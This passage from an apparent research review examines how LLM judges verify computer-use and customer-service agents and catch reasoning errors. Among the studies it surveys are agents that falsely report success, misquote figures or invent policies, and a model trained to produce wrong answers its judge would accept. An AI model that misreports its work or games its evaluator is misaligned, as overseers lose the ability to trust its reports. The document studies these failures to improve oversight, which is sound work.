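Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a judge that investigates the computer after the agent has finished. The October 2026 paper covers agents that operate phones, desktops and websites. On a live machine, the judge works in five steps:

1. It inspects the context. Before deciding what to check, it looks at which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are laid out.
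2. It writes requirements. Each one describes how things should be at the end, and the judge marks it as essential or optional. Only the user's instruction can create an essential requirement. If the task is to save a note, the text and the saved file are requirements, while the folder where the app keeps notes is only a place to look.
3. It chooses checks. It can take a screenshot and read the text on it, or use code to open files, query databases and read settings. Each result helps it choose what to inspect next. It can't change anything on the machine.
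4. It separates observed evidence from asserted evidence. A file's contents or a screenshot taken after an action counts as observed. The agent's completion message is asserted, as is a screenshot from before the action. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but can't confirm a requirement. The software that runs the checks assigns these labels, and it rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.
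5. It decides or abstains. One observation of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but ruling one out takes two separate checks. The run passes if every essential requirement is confirmed and fails if any is ruled out. Otherwise the judge gives no verdict.

In one of the paper's examples, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips, then reported success. A judge looking at the final screen passed the run. VeriCUA read the phone's media store and found the extra recordings.

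The main comparison is between VeriCUA and a single-pass judge that read the instruction and the final screenshot and answered in one word. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmarks' official checking programs supplied the reference labels. The percentages below are calculated from the counts implied by the published rates, with VeriCUA's abstentions counted as flags.

| Environment | Failures flagged: single-pass judge | Failures flagged: VeriCUA | Successes flagged: single-pass judge | Successes flagged: VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided |
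|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 85% | 93% | 30% | 12% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 72% | 86% | 25% | 29% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 75% | 95% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

Many of VeriCUA's flags were abstentions. Of the 41 failures on AndroidWorld, for instance, it rejected 29, accepted 3 and left 9 undecided. It rejected 71% of failures outright there, 68% on OSWorld and 66% on ScienceBoard, less than the single-pass judge flagged on each benchmark. But its rejections were far more reliable. It wrongly rejected none of the 33 successes on AndroidWorld, about 4 of 160 on OSWorld and 3 of 40 on ScienceBoard. The rest of its false alarms were abstentions.

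At a release gate, people would have to review the undecided cases, which make up 18% to 30% of all runs. The judge rules out a requirement only when two checks agree, which probably leaves more failures undecided.

Code checks helped mainly by letting the judge reach a verdict in more cases. When Sun and colleagues restricted the judge to the phone's screen, it decided 45% of the AndroidWorld cases instead of 82% and accepted 19 of the 33 successes instead of 29. It accepted 3 of the 41 failures either way. Checking stored files and app databases therefore let the judge confirm a good deal of work that the screen didn't show.

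The judge is somewhat weaker on false claims of completion, the failures that matter most here. It rejected about 80% of them across the three environments, still more than either of the methods it was compared with. Some apparent misses are errors in the labels. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official program was wrong about roughly 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs that it marked as failed and VeriCUA accepted.

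The advantage shrinks when the judge has only a recording. On 1,019 human-labelled recordings, VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash was 87.2% accurate, and a single call to the same model was 87.0% accurate. Single calls to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached 89.7% and 89.5%. On the 284 hardest recordings, exploration raised Gemini 3 Flash from 57.0% to 70.4%, about the same as a single call to Opus 4.8 (69.7%). Exploration also used around 350,000 tokens per recording. A more thorough search can't recover details missing from the recording, but it can find ones the judge overlooked, such as a map from 18 steps before the end of a run that showed a closer park than the one the agent chose.

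### Matching screenshots to criteria

Judges of web agents usually have to work from recordings, because a developer can't query an outside shop's database. The Universal Verifier, published by Rosset and colleagues in April 2026, is designed to extract as much information as possible from the screenshots in these recordings.

It first writes a list of criteria without seeing the run, using only the task. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant few for each. This avoids giving the model dozens of images at once or relying on the last few, which can miss something that appeared briefly in the middle of a long run. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

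The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone and then with the screenshots. Scoring without screenshots first stops the model from using them to support a claim that the agent had no basis for. If the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the verifier relies on the screenshots. It caught one agent reporting that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2% when the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%. In a separate step, the verifier looks for side effects that the criteria don't cover, such as an item added to a shopping cart when the user had only asked the agent to compare delivery times.

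The verifier reports a process score, which is the share of available points the agent earned, and an outcome, which is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. The two differ mostly when something outside the agent's control interferes. For example, an agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page without having the password can earn full process points, even though the outcome is a failure. A judge that gave only one score would have to either credit a purchase that never happened or penalise an agent that made no mistake.

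Much of the development work went into the criteria. Models that write rubrics tend to add requirements nobody asked for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also demanded ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With those three criteria removed and the rest revised, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues describe three other flaws:

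- Criteria that depend on one another punish a single mistake several times. If an agent picks the wrong neighbourhood, a second criterion about searching for hotels "in that neighbourhood" costs it further points.
- A model that writes and scores the rubric in one step tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did.
- Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. A criterion about the price of a window seat makes sense only if there is a direct flight, so the verifier drops it when there is none.

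They estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels during development.

### A stricter model and a better method

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, their own collection of human-labelled runs. When judging outcomes, it accepted 1% of the failed runs in a set of 140 runs labelled in-house and 8% in a set of 106 labelled by outside annotators, so its error recall was 99% and 92% respectively. It also rejected 32% and 31% of the successful runs, so it errs towards flagging too much. The 31% represents only about five runs, because the published rates imply that the outside set contained about 17 successes. The 99% recall may not carry over to new data, because the developers also used the in-house set to refine the verifier over 32 experiments.

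The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, a newer model than the two older judges used, so Rosset and colleagues also tested those judges with GPT-5.2 and their own verifier with older models. These tests on the in-house set help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

| Judge | Model | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 0.31 |
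| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 64% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 85% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 0.64 |

With GPT-5.2, all three judges caught more failures but also rejected more successes, and WebJudge's overall agreement with the human labels fell. When all the judges used the same model, the Universal Verifier caught more failures than the older judges and raised fewer false alarms. Its method therefore distinguished good runs from bad ones better, but much of the near-zero rate of accepted failures came from the choice of model. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2, the verifier flagged about 95% of the failures and 21% of the successes, which may suit a developer who doesn't want to lose a third of the good runs.

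### Annotators who changed their minds

The outside annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output. They then read its verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome judgments, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure.

One annotator described several of these cases. An agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche had applied all the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. Another agent found a list of neighbourhood maps and never gave it to the user. A third listed services offered at a UPS location, but none of them appeared in any screenshot. The annotator had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services, which is the same mistake judges make when they rely on plausibility.

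These examples suggest that the verifier found real errors that people had missed. But the annotators may also have deferred to a detailed and confident explanation. The study didn't control for this, for example by showing some annotators a wrong verdict with equally detailed reasons.

The choice of labels changes the results considerably. The rates above for the outside set use labels that the annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasons. Against their original labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the successful runs, and its kappa was 0.39 instead of about 0.6. The annotators' original labels agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, so the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with one another holds only for the later labels. The later labels also favour the Universal Verifier over WebVoyager and WebJudge, because the annotators never read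 the reasons those two gave.

Verdicts also depend on the standard for success. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original experts had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

### What rules and state checks leave out

The write rule from the tau2-bench study is reliable and easy to apply because someone has already worked out whether each task calls for a change. A deployed service has no such annotations. The study suggests specifying whether a write should occur for each type of request, but at the airline desk the same request to cancel is allowed for some tickets and forbidden for others. A rule for that service would also have to apply the fare conditions and find the facts they depend on.

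A full comparison of the final database catches more, but it can't show how the agent got there or what it told the customer. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state through a violation, and they test for it with four comparisons:

- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the written rules.
- Policy faithfulness compares what the agent says about the rules with the rules themselves.
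- Execution consistency compares the actions the agent says it took with its actual tool calls.
- Data faithfulness compares the prices, dates and other details that the agent reports with the data its tools returned.

Three of the four involve statements the agent makes, which leave no trace in the database. An agent that invents a refund policy or misquotes a price can still leave every record correct. Most violations by Mistral Large 3, one of the three agents tested on tau-bench, were misstatements of this kind. For Kimi K2 Thinking, 78% of violations concerned the policy, in either the agent's actions or its statements.

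Cao and colleagues also checked whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered every question. Before these requirements applied, the agents solved 18% to 58% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the agent and the domain. When a success had to pass all six checks, they solved 2% to 24%.

A program could do some of this checking by comparing a claimed refund with the list of tool calls, or a quoted price with the order record, but something must first extract the claim from the reply. It is harder to write a rule that detects when a sentence misrepresents a policy. Cao and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge for all of these decisions, so its errors could affect their counts, although they reviewed 131 of the cases by hand. That review also found faults in the benchmark's state-based scoring, including tasks that overlooked legitimate ways to help the customer and runs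 that succeeded only because the simulated customer misbehaved.

People find policy questions hard too. In the tau2-bench study, the two annotators initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of episodes. They then narrowed the question to whether the final state complied, and agreement rose to 74%, with a kappa of 0.31. Labeling every episode compliant would have matched their final labels about 69% of the time. The judges in the main test, the write rule and the state-based scoring did no better.

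Rules and model judges often miss different errors, as the combined checker for clinical records showed, so using both can raise recall. Both can still accept a run in which the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the right records but changes nothing it shouldn't, which leaves the database as it would be if the conclusion were right.

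## Reasoning errors: judging an argument without redoing it

A judge can catch some errors with no outside evidence. Suppose an agent is asked how long a pump delivering 12 litres a minute takes to fill a 1.8-cubic-metre tank. It writes that 1.8 cubic metres is 180 litres, divides by 12 and answers 15 minutes. But a cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the tank holds 1,800 litres and takes 150 minutes to fill.

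A judge that checks whether the reasoning looks plausible finds a conversion, a correct division and an answer in sensible units, so it accepts the run. One that solves the problem first gets 150 minutes, sees that the agent got 15, and flags the run. But this check depends on the judge's own solution being correct. If the judge also takes a cubic metre to be 100 litres, it gets 15 minutes and accepts the run. If it makes some other mistake, it still flags the agent's answer, but it would have flagged a correct answer too.

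### Why a judge might accept a bad argument

There are four main explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The judge can't solve the problem | Its verdicts are worse on problems it fails when working alone |
| The candidate's argument sways it (anchoring) | It solves the problem alone but accepts a wrong answer that it reads first |
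| It shares the author's mistake | Working alone, it makes the same mistake |
| Its effort is spread thin over a long text | It misses different errors on each reading, and catches them in short excerpts |

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple model of the first explanation. The judge solves the problem itself and accepts only an answer that matches its own. Let c be the chance that its own answer is right and k the number of possible answers. It accepts a correct answer with probability c, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers,

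recall = 1 − (1 − c) / (k − 1),

and its balanced accuracy is

1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

For a judge that outputs only yes or no, this is also the area under the ROC curve. It falls to 0.5 when the judge solves problems no better than guessing.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a judge that solves 60% of the problems has a recall of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. With free-text answers, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so recall approaches 100%. A judge that worked out its own answer to every problem would therefore err mostly by rejecting good work. Yet the familiar pattern is few false alarms and many missed errors, which inability alone can't explain. A judge with that pattern must also be accepting answers when unsure, following the candidate's argument or repeating its mistakes.

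A judge's ability still limits how well it can do. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared the formula's ceiling with Claude Sonnet's verdicts on three tasks.

| Task | Solved alone | Predicted ceiling | Observed area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths, five options | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, four options | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

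On research maths, Sonnet barely beat guessing when it worked alone, and its verdicts were no better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-flash showed the same contrast, scoring 0.76 on science, where it solved 73% of the questions, and 0.31 on maths, where it solved 8%. Claude Haiku was the one exception, scoring 0.79 on science against a ceiling of 0.69, possibly because a weaker model solves more problems when given reasoning to follow. The general pattern also appears in *No Free Labels*, where GPT-4o's agreement with experts was near chance on questions it had answered wrongly.

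### Anchoring on a wrong answer

Judges also accept wrong answers to problems they can solve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, answer grade-school maths questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so only about 20% of its answers were right. Zhou then trained it to produce answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows how many wrong answers Qwen3 4B flagged under different procedures.

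| How the judge works | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Reads the answer and scores it, before the training | 35% |
| The same, after the training | 9% |
| Reads the answer, with an instruction to recompute it | 28% |
| Writes its own answer first, then compares | 99% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 99% |

The third and fourth rows cover 128 questions, and the others cover 1,319. The judge rejected 3% to 4% of correct answers whether it scored the answer it was reading or solved the problem without seeing the answer. Anchoring therefore lowered its recall but hardly affected its false alarms.

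Zhou also derives a test for anchoring. A judge that compares a wrong answer with its own independent one can accept it only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of these problems, which puts the limit at 7%. When told to recompute, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Telling a judge to redo the work doesn't make its solution independent once it has read someone else's.

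These answers are an extreme case because training selected them for fooling the judge, but the judge had accepted 65% of the wrong answers even before training. Some of the benefit of solving first may also come from more computation. In a repeat of the experiment that trained Gemma 3 12B, the judge that scored a finished answer could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on.

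Judges also anchor on earlier evaluations. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight judges shifted their scores when the input included one, though the effect was weaker for code review. In a test with GPT-4.1, a warning did not reduce the shift, and step-by-step reasoning made it 48% larger.

Common evaluation software doesn't guard against this. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined the default judges in eight widely used frameworks. Of the 24 configurations for tasks with a checkable answer, none made the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, the procedure that caught only 28% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

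### Mistakes the judge makes too

Solving first helps only if the judge gets the problem right. In one of Gozel's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 versions of a function that merges intervals when they overlap or touch, working in batches of eight and building on the two highest-scoring versions each time. Half of each version's score came from unit tests and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. The winning version wrongly treated (1, 2) and (3, 4) as touching and merged them into (1, 4). Opus cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 versions scored at least 0.8 overall while failing a hidden set of tests.

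This judge had read the code closely, so neither haste nor length explains the miss. When Gozel asked Opus to write the function itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its solutions contained variants of the same misconception. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 versions scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

Gozel then had Opus write its own solution before judging. On the interval task, Opus's solution was correct, so no faulty version scored highly. On a second task, parsing durations, its solution accepted malformed input, and the number of high-scoring faulty versions rose from 37 and 41 in the original runs to 50 and 75. A developer can check for such errors in advance by having the judge solve the tasks and running its solutions against hidden tests, which cost Gozel about 15 pence for Opus.

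Zhou found the same dependence on ability with programming problems, using the program each judge rated highest out of 16. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, the acceptance rate for these programs exceeded their true pass rate by 38 percentage points, but by only 23 points when the model committed to its own solution first. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points.

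Errors also carry over from one model to another. After Zhou's training, which used only Qwen3 4B's verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of the wrong maths answers, up from 48%, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. On programming problems, three judges from two model families all accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate that independent mistakes would produce. Judges can accept the same wrong answer because they would make the same mistake themselves, or because they share a tendency to accept plausible text. The maths results fit the second explanation, since Qwen3 4B rejected nearly all the wrong answers once it had worked out its own. The interval mistake fits the first, since Opus also made it when working alone. The simplest way to tell the two cases apart is to repeat the test with the judge solving the problem first.

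Several other studies find that models tend to fail on the same items:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger for accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same architecture.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary judges with decision models, which return only probabilities. The two kinds made correlated errors. The data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.
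- Kamoi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 caught far fewer of its own errors than of Llama 2's is consistent with shared mistakes, but GPT-4's errors may also have been harder to spot.

A second judge adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Shared mistakes can also get past checks that need no reference answer. One such check looks for contradictions, since a model that outputs both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an error several models make consistently produces no contradiction.

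A judge can sometimes reject a wrong majority answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a visual puzzle on which 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, 8 gave another, and only one attempt was right. Judges that read all the reasoning selected the correct answer. They identified the treatment of the pattern's edges as the only difference between the attempts, and chose the minority answer to cover that uncertainty. Over the whole benchmark, such choices solved seven more instances than a majority vote. These judges could compare several arguments, whereas a judge of a single agent run usually has only one.

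### Finding the wrong step in a long argument

One false claim can invalidate a proof even if every later step follows from it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that such an error can be invisible on a surface reading. A judge that has to name the faulty step can't rely on a general impression of the proof.

ProcessBench, released in 2024, made this a standard test. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a set of step-by-step solutions by open-weight models to maths problems from school to olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. The main score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of correct solutions in which the judge flags nothing, and the share of faulty solutions in which its first flag falls on the marked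 step. A judge gets no credit for flagging a faulty solution at the wrong step.

Finding the first error is harder than classifying steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 on 100 synthetic arguments of 7 to 10 steps. The model classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the arguments.

Newer tests use longer and harder material. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested judges on Hard2Verify, which has 200 human-labelled solutions to competition problems with open-ended answers. A typical solution has about nine steps, four of them wrong. They scored the judges by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall and specificity over steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

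Opus 4.6 again had higher precision (82%) than recall (62.5%), and those figures imply that it flagged about 10% of the correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored in the high 70s to low 80s on both measures, so the gap isn't inevitable on this task. Opus 4.6 scored only 58.4 on DeltaBench, which has long reasoning records in science, coding and general reasoning. The length of the records may partly explain the low score, but DeltaBench's subjects and labels are different too.

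Repeated readings are better evidence that judges spread their effort thin. The best of three readings by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, scored about 69 on Hard2Verify. When three copies of the model discussed their findings, the score rose to 82.3, almost entirely because recall improved. Across the groups of judges in the study, simply pooling every error found in any reading achieved most of the improvement. A model that could not recognise these errors would not find more of them by reading again, so many of the misses must have been lapses.

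Rereading helps much less on shorter material. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges repeatedly choose the better of two chatbot responses. The correlation between a judge's errors on different attempts, where 1 means it always makes the same errors, was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. This suggests that too little effort matters mainly for long arguments with many places to go wrong. A more direct test would put the same faulty step in a short argument and a long one.

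For agents that use tools, a step can also be neither right nor wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) includes a neutral label for such steps, and judges often marked them positive.

### Grading whole proofs

A judge can't grade a proof by comparing final answers, because it has to assess the argument itself. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs by five models for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. They passed 67.7% of them, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The table shows three of the seven LLM judges. The approximate figures are calculated from the published pass rates.

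| Judge | Flawed proofs flagged | Sound proofs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 62% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | about 2% |

The judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. Some were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without a derivation. A proof's appearance may also have affected some judges' scores. Scores from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max rose slightly with the amount of mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17), but those from GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

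In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 flawed versions with scores from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Two human graders reached 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 when given only the problem and the proof, and no model reached 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme.

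Some judges graded too generously even when they had the correct solution. With the most common of 16 scores as the grade, Gemini 3 Pro was 1.4 points too high on average, Kimi K2.5 was 2.2 points too high, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.6 points too low. Several smaller models did better without the correct solution, because when they had it they failed to follow it and invented things instead. The test used only 48 proofs from six problems, so small differences between judges are weak evidence that one is better.

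*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), however, cites earlier work by Dekoninck and colleagues in which frontier models judged the correctness of proofs well. In its own trials, cheaper models were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain authors.

### A planted fallacy that is hard to miss

The results for flawed proofs differ greatly from those for deliberately broken reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) gave judges 500 pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, with one answer in each pair explained more clearly. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the clearer answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed the same. A judge that had preferred this answer should now prefer the other one. The study counts an unchanged verdict as a missed fallacy, after subtracting the changes that occur when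 the same judge reads the same text twice.

| Judge | Fallacies overlooked | Already preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 2% |

The last column is each judge's error rate on the original pairs, averaged over the study's other tests on the same set of questions. This rate matters because a judge that preferred the other answer from the start is right to keep its verdict, but the formula still counts this as an oversight. Most of current judges' failures could be of this kind. The eight decision models in the study overlooked between 1% and 12% by the same measure.

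These low rates are weak evidence of how well judges catch subtle errors. In one rewritten answer about the price of a pen, the argument involves unicorn horns and "the square root of a dragon's scale". The judge also has a sound answer beside it for comparison. The test shows that current judges read the reasoning, not just the conclusion, but a sensible-looking argument with one false step is much harder to judge.

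### When checking is easier than solving

There is a strong case that a judge doesn't need to match the agent's ability. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort because the solver has to search through many possibilities, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Chen, Wei and colleagues accept this and limit their model accordingly. They note that checking is easier when a rubric or outside evidence supplies the standard, or when an easy local check is enough, such as testing the units, a boundary case or a single step of a proof. In the pump example, a judge that checks only the conversion finds the error without calculating a time.

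Formal proofs are the clearest case of judging an argument without redoing it. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules, however long or ingenious the proof is. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the proof seems. A person or a model must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim.

Executable tests also replace reading with checking, but only for the cases they cover. In Gozel's interval experiment, every version passed all the visible tests. One test checked that (1, 2) and (2, 3) merge, which both the correct and faulty functions do, but none included a pair such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The hidden tests used random inputs, and the first input exposed the error.

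Developers can sometimes design a task so that nobody has to check the argument. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, asks models to prove claims that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have one.

Most agents' arguments are in prose, so a judge has no proof-checking kernel to rely on and may not know which individual step it needs to check. Omissions are particularly hard to find by checking only what is written. Suppose an agent has to find every solution of x² = 5x, divides both sides by x and answers 5. Substituting 5 into the equation confirms that it is a solution, but the agent has lost the solution x = 0. The judge will notice only if it questions the division or solves the equation itself.

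## Splitting the judgment into smaller checks

In the x² = 5x example, a judge asked only whether the solution looks right may never examine the step that lost a root, while a judge asked "Could the agent have divided by zero?" must look at the division. Many judging systems therefore replace one overall verdict with a set of narrower questions. This usually raises recall, but it can raise the false-alarm rate even more if one failed check is enough to fail the run.

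### How one verdict hides a local error

An overall quality score for a 30-step run with one wrong step will mostly reflect the 29 correct steps. The score also combines accuracy, completeness and efficiency. *SESSE* (2026), which proposes a way to break judgments up, points out that when two judges disagree on a single yes-or-no verdict, nobody can tell which aspect they disagree about.

A general question also leaves the judge to decide what to check. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on reports by an agent that inspects a simulated cloud account for security weaknesses. Of the 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 had one flaw each, which in 12 reports was a missing finding. When asked for a plain verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 12 of those reports, Haiku 5.5 accepted 10 and Opus 5.5 accepted 9. When given six yes-or-no checks that a person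 had written for each account, Sonnet caught all 48 flaws and still passed about 96% of the correct reports.

There are three common ways to split a judgment, shown here for the refund agent:

- **By requirement.** The judge answers a question about each thing the task demands, such as whether the agent checked eligibility and whether it refunded the authorised amount.
- **By step.** The judge assesses one action at a time in light of what came before it. The step-checking judge at the support desk did this within a single reading.
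- **By quality dimension.** One or more judges assess the whole run separately for each kind of fault, such as bad reasoning, wrong tool calls or wasted effort.

A judge can catch omissions when its questions are drawn from the task. For example, if the task requires an eligibility check, the list includes a question about it even when the agent skipped the check. Claim-by-claim fact checking can't catch such omissions because it draws its questions from the agent's answer.

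Separate questions may also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one aspect raises the ratings of the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives this as its reason for having judges assess one criterion at a time.

Single checks can be very accurate when the violation is clear. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses a judge with 109 criteria. For each criterion, a task author prepared one clean example and one with an unambiguous violation. In three runs over these examples, the judge missed the violation in 11 of 327 checks and wrongly flagged the clean example in 1 of 327.

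Judges make mistakes on single criteria in agents' real work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges wrongly passing and wrongly failing work. One judge overlooked repetitive test code that broke a rule because some of the other tests followed the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that correctly described a GitHub filter because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

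### When any failed check fails the run

The simplest rule for combining checks is that a run passes only if every check passes. Suppose there are n checks, and each wrongly fails a correct run with probability f. If these mistakes are independent,

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Now suppose a run contains one error that only one of the checks covers, and that this check catches it with probability r. The other checks can still fail the run by accident, so

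recall = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table shows the result when r is 60% and f is 5%.

| Checks | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 45 points |
| 10 | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 20 | 85% | 64% | 21 points |

Each added check raises recall, even though none of the new checks covers the error. The new checks fail faulty and correct runs at the same rate, so the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate, (r − f)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹, shrinks. With ten checks and a prevalence of 5%, only about 9% of flags would be correct, compared with 39% for the single check. Even at *MBABench-2.0*'s rate of one false alarm in 327, a correct run would have a 3% chance of failing at least one of ten checks and a 26% chance of failing at least one of 100.

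A new check is worth adding if it covers an error that the others don't. When Asgari and colleagues increased the number of hand-written checks from two to four to six, the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52% to 74% to 100%, and the share of correct reports passed stayed at 96%. Twelve checks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the same accounts also caught every flaw, but they passed only 4% of the correct reports. Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something that wasn't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate to within 2 percentage points, so treating the checks as independent was a good approximation.

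Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries written from source texts. Human annotators had marked half of the 160 responses as faithful to the source and the other half as containing an unsupported claim.

| Judge's instructions | Unfaithful responses flagged | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Give one free-form verdict | 88% | 19% |
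| 3 checks, all must pass | 93% | 23% |
| 6 checks, all must pass | 96% | 44% |
| 10 checks, all must pass | 95% | 59% |

With more than three checks, the judge gained almost no recall and rejected many more sound responses. More than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed one check that forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, which the annotators had allowed.

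There are several ways to soften the rule, each with a cost:

- The developer can tolerate one failed check. For one set of generated checks, this raised the share of correct security reports that passed from 6% to 69%. But any flawed report that only one check had caught now passes too.
- The judge can read all the checks as one paragraph and give a single verdict. It then passed 75% of the faithful RAGTruth responses instead of 41%, because one borderline inference no longer failed a response. This gives up some of the separation that the checks were meant to provide.
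- The developer can average the checks, but this brings back the dilution. If a run has 20 equally weighted checks, a serious error that fails one of them lowers the score by only 5 points out of 100. Averaging also penalises one mistake several times if several checks depend on it, the problem Rosset and colleagues found in their early rubrics. Under an all-must-pass rule, by contrast, the run fails either way.

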